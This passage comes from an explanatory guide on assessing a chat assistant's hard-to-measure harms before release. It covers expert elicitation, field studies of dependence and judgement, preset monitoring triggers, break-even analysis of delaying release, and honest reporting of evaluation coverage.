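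The best-known way to do this is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to work published in 1963. Experts answer in several rounds and see each other's answers without names. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a later version called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the material alone and makes a first estimate with written reasons. The organisers then lead a discussion of the main disagreements, each expert makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine the results.

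The question needs an answer that somebody could eventually check, so the staff settle on this one: two years after release, how much narrower will the spread of users' answers to 20 contested policy questions be than that of similar people who don't use the assistant? Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports asking nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in this form. A single model of ransomware attacks required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so a developer in a hurry should ask about very few quantities.

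The discussion may be more useful than the numbers. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. One expert might take "uniformity" to mean that more people accept the same facts, which could be good, while another might think it means that minority views disappear. The staff need to find such differences before they combine the experts' numbers.

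The organisers should combine the estimates by giving each expert's full probability distribution equal weight, rather than by averaging the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the spread will narrow by 0% to 2%, and another is 90% sure that it will narrow by 10% to 12%. Averaging the ends gives 5% to 7%, a range that neither expert thinks is likely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls this kind of averaging a common and rather severe mistake. If the developer would be worried by a narrowing of more than 8%, the averaged range makes that look almost impossible, while equal weighting puts its probability at about 50%.

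Cooke and colleagues give a real example from food safety. Organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their pooled estimate was close to 200.

The organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 such questions. They used most of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, and the weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Pooling with equal weights still achieved much of the gain over simply averaging the middle estimates, which typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as equal pooling and 1.65 times as large as weighted pooling. A developer without time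 to write good test questions should therefore still pool with equal weights rather than average the middle estimates.

Cooke developed the weighting method himself, although anyone can check the data. The larger problem is that all 580 questions had answers that researchers could look up. Nobody has a track record of predicting how chat assistants affect public opinion, so the staff should treat the panel's figures as informed beliefs.

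Some researchers have used language models in place of the experts. *Scalable Delphi* cites one study in which the models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's. Asking one model for nine opinions would also be a questionable way to study how uniform opinions are.

### A field study of dependence and judgement

Dependence and weakened judgement affect individuals, so the developer can study these harms by giving the assistant to some people before others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what a short study can detect in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Software enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants.

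Compared with the one-day group, people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness is small, and the researchers found no significant change in mood or broader well-being. Two weeks after the study ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

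Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The developer therefore shouldn't limit its own study to people who use AI for companionship.

People could join the study only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This rule made the study possible, but the people it excluded may be the most dependent users.

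The developer's own study could treat refusing to give up the assistant as an outcome. Half the participants get the assistant for four weeks and half stay on a waiting list. At the start and end, everyone fills in questionnaires about loneliness and time spent with other people. Then the staff offer the first group money to go without the assistant for three days, and count how many refuse.

To decide how many people to recruit, the staff can use a standard approximation:

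people per group ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. With d = 0.1 and r = 0.8, each group needs 576 people, or 1,152 in all. Without the questionnaires at the start, r is 0 and each group needs 1,600 people. At $40 a week, paying 1,152 people for four weeks costs about $184,000.

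The same study can also cover judgement. In the repeat trial by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the participants with an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others to begin with. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help did worse once the researchers removed it, but they too had chosen whether to ask. The study also found that people used AI more when each request cost them less, which suggests that a developer's design choices affect how much people rely on the product.

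The developer can settle part of this by random assignment. Half of the early users get a full answer at once, and the other half get a hint first. After four weeks, everyone works through some unfamiliar problems alone, such as spotting the flaw in a sales pitch. With 288 people in each group and no baseline scores, the study could reliably detect only differences no smaller than about 0.24 standard deviations. The gap between people with and without AI in Liu and colleagues' repeat trial was 0.20, so the staff also set some similar problems at the start. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, the study can reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.19.

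If the staff find no effect, they can say that large effects within four weeks are unlikely, but they can't say much about effects in the second year.

### Monitoring with triggers set in advance

The developer can watch for harms that take longer to appear after release, but its staff have to choose an indicator, a level that counts as alarming, and an action to take at that level before release. If they wait until they have seen the numbers, they can nearly always find a reason to accept them.

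Researchers have already used questionnaires that could serve as indicators. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists published scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues used them in a four-week trial, where the average dependence score after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people scored near the bottom, so the average would barely move if a few became severely dependent. The developer should therefore count the people who score 3 or more.

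Questions about affection for the assistant wouldn't be enough to measure dependence, because young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated it with constant use, efficiency, delegating tasks and losing the ability to do things themselves. The staff add a question about how often people hand over work they could easily do alone.

Suppose the developer surveys 2,000 randomly chosen users every month, and 2% of them score 3 or more at the start. The staff set the trigger at 3%, or 60 people. If the true rate stays at 2%, chance would produce a result that high in fewer than one survey in 500. A trigger at 2.2% would go off by chance in more than one month in four, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. But the higher trigger is slower to catch a real increase. If the true rate rises to 3%, each survey has only about a 50% chance of setting it off, though the chance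 that at least one of three surveys will is almost 90%.

A rise from 2% to 3% among a million users is 10,000 more people. If the developer releases the assistant to 100,000 people first, the same rise is 1,000 more people, and a survey of 2,000 users detects it equally well. This is a good argument for a staged release.

The survey also needs a comparison group. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain some of the changes they saw. People still on the waiting list can provide the comparison for loneliness, though not for dependence on an assistant they don't have. The developer should also survey people who have stopped using the assistant, because otherwise the data will leave out anyone who quit after a bad experience.

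If the survey reaches 3%, a named manager must stop new sign-ups within a week and reopen the scope.

### Whether to delay the release

Suppose the staff believe that three more months of work would make the assistant less likely to cause dependence, and that the delay would cost $2 million. They don't know how many people it would help. Break-even analysis asks how many it would have to help to be worth the cost. If each affected user suffers $5,000 of harm, the answer is:

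$2,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 400 users, or 0.04% of one million

The staff can now ask the experts an easier question, which is whether the delay would spare at least 500 users. If every expert thinks it would, the delay is worthwhile, even if their best guesses range from 1,000 to 50,000.

The case for the delay depends on how many users it would protect, which may be far fewer than the number who become dependent. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. At that rate, a million users would include 1,500 such people. If each case involved $5,000 of harm, the extra work would have to prevent 27% of them to justify the delay. If the developer spends the three months on something else, the delay only postpones the harm.

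US regulators use the same method. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The official guide is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration revised it, but the government rescinded the revision in January 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. That version tells agencies to consider a "threshold analysis", its name for break-even analysis, when they can't quantify important benefits. The circular doesn't bind AI developers, and it presents the method as one aid among others.

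The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, gives the method a larger role. He argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that agencies should use it when quantification is impossible. He had noted in *Nonquantifiable* (2013) that it works best when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound on the benefits.

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) replied that the case for the method was unproven. He doubted that people who can't make a reliable estimate can set reliable bounds. Groups tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, especially when their members think alike and have approved similar projects before without trouble. Farber suggested consulting a wider pool of experts, which is one reason to use the panel for this question too.

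He also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the delay would spare 100 users and a 20% chance that it would spare 4,000. It would probably spare fewer than 400, but the expected number is:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 880 users

On average, then, the delay is worth more than twice what it costs.

The $5,000 figure is a value judgement, and break-even analysis doesn't justify it. To break even at $500 per user, the delay would have to spare 4,000 people, and at $50,000 only 40. Sunstein proposed using known values as limits. Regulators valued a statistical life at about $9 million, for example, so a lesser harm should presumably count for less. Farber objects that the $9 million comes from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, which has little to do with what a society would pay for cleaner water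 or wheelchair access. In any case, a ceiling of $9 million doesn't help in choosing between $500 and $50,000. Farber would rather survey the public than rely on officials' intuitions, but economists disagree about whether such surveys measure what people really value.

The cost estimate is also incomplete because the $2 million covers only the developer's loss. If the delay also deprives each of the million users of $3 worth of help, the total cost is $5 million and the break-even point rises to 1,000 users.

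Finally, the method can make a decision look like a choice between yes and no. Farber describes how the US Department of Justice proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons. The standards passed the break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones, but the department refused, for reasons that Farber found dubious. The chat assistant's developer also has more than two options:

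| Option | Cost | Users spared | Value at $5,000 each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delay for three months | $2 million | 500 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Release to 100,000 people first | $0.5 million | 350 | $1.75 million | $1.25 million |

The delay passes the test, but the staged release is better, so the developer chooses it and runs the monthly survey for three months before giving everyone else access.

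### The finished record

| Harm | Weight | Decision | Evidence before full release | What it leaves unknown | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 10 | Other evidence | Four-week study; three monthly surveys | Effects beyond four months | 3% of surveyed users score 3 or more |
| Weakened judgement | 9 | Other evidence | Unaided problems at the start and end of the same study | Effects beyond four weeks | A longer study by anyone; otherwise a review after one year |
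| Uniformity of opinion | 7 | Other evidence | Estimates from nine experts | Whether it happens at all | A survey of users and non-users after one year |
| Instructions for self-harm | 4 | Test | Single prompts and long simulated conversations | What users do afterwards | Two serious complaints in a month |
| Hateful replies | 3 | Test | Prompts in ten languages | Other languages | Launch in a new language |
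| Leaks of personal data | 3 | Test | Attempts to extract planted records | Attacks nobody has thought of | A new memory or search feature |
| Help with scams | 2 | Test | Requests for fraudulent messages | Whether the messages would fool anyone | A new voice feature |
| Copying of protected text | 2 | Test | Requests for passages from known books | Books outside the sample | New training data |

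The harms that the staff scoped out come after these eight, each with a reason.

By the usual definition, coverage is now 100%, because the developer has some evidence about every harm. That figure would be worse than useless in a system card, since it treats nine people's estimates as equal to thousands of test prompts. The staff should divide the total by type of evidence: 35% of the weight rests on tests, 47.5% on a short study, and 17.5% on expert opinion alone. The system card can then print one sentence about the gap:

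> Our release tests cover five of the eight main harms we identified, which account for 35% of the total by our own weights. We have at most four months of evidence on emotional dependence and weakened judgement, and only expert estimates on uniformity of opinion. None of this rules out serious harm from longer use.

Readers will want this sentence next to the test scores. Few of them would find it in an appendix.

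### Changing one weight

Someone could reasonably object that instructions for self-harm deserve more than a 4. The table shows how changing only that weight affects weighted coverage by tests.

| Weight for self-harm | Weight of tested harms | Weight of untested harms | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| 8 | 18 | 26 | 41% |
| 16 | 26 | 26 | 50% |
| 33 | 43 | 26 | 62% |
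| 100 | 110 | 26 | 81% |

The headline figure can vary widely depending on one judgement. But weighted coverage would reach the 62.5% given by the simple count only if self-harm mattered about eight times as much as the staff thought, and more than three times as much as dependence, which some people do believe.

The third column doesn't change, because giving an easy harm more weight raises the percentage without removing any of the untested harm. A developer should therefore publish both the percentage and the untested total. Lowering the weight of a hard harm reduces the untested total, but in this example no single reduction eliminates it. Even if the staff gave emotional dependence a weight of 0, the tests would still cover only 47%.

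### Signs of a record filled in for form's sake

A developer could fill in every cell of the record without changing anything about the release. A reviewer can start by checking the dates. If staff set the weights after they had the test results, the weights may only reflect which tests they had already run.

A reviewer can also swap the reasons given for two of the hard-to-measure harms. If the record still makes sense, whoever wrote it probably didn't think about either harm specifically. For example, "We will continue to monitor this area" could be written about every harm on the list, and probably about any product.

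Some triggers can't work. A survey of 50 users is too small to distinguish a 2% rate of high scorers from a 3% rate, since a 2% rate would produce only one high scorer on average. A trigger might also be set at a level no product has ever reached, or lead only to a meeting. Evaluators can also ask who has the authority to stop sign-ups and whether that person knows about it.

The reviewer should be suspicious of expert estimates if all the experts work for the developer, if they gave single numbers without ranges, or if nobody disagreed. For a break-even calculation, the reviewer should ask for the result with a tenth of the assumed harm per user and with ten times the assumed harm. If the decision changes and the record shows only the figure that favours release, the staff may have chosen that figure after deciding to release.

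The most telling sign of a problem is that the scoping record didn't change the developer's plans. In the example, the record led to a $184,000 study, a staged release and an awkward sentence in the system card. If the tests, launch date and features are the same as those planned before the scoping exercise, a reviewer should ask which decision the record changed.
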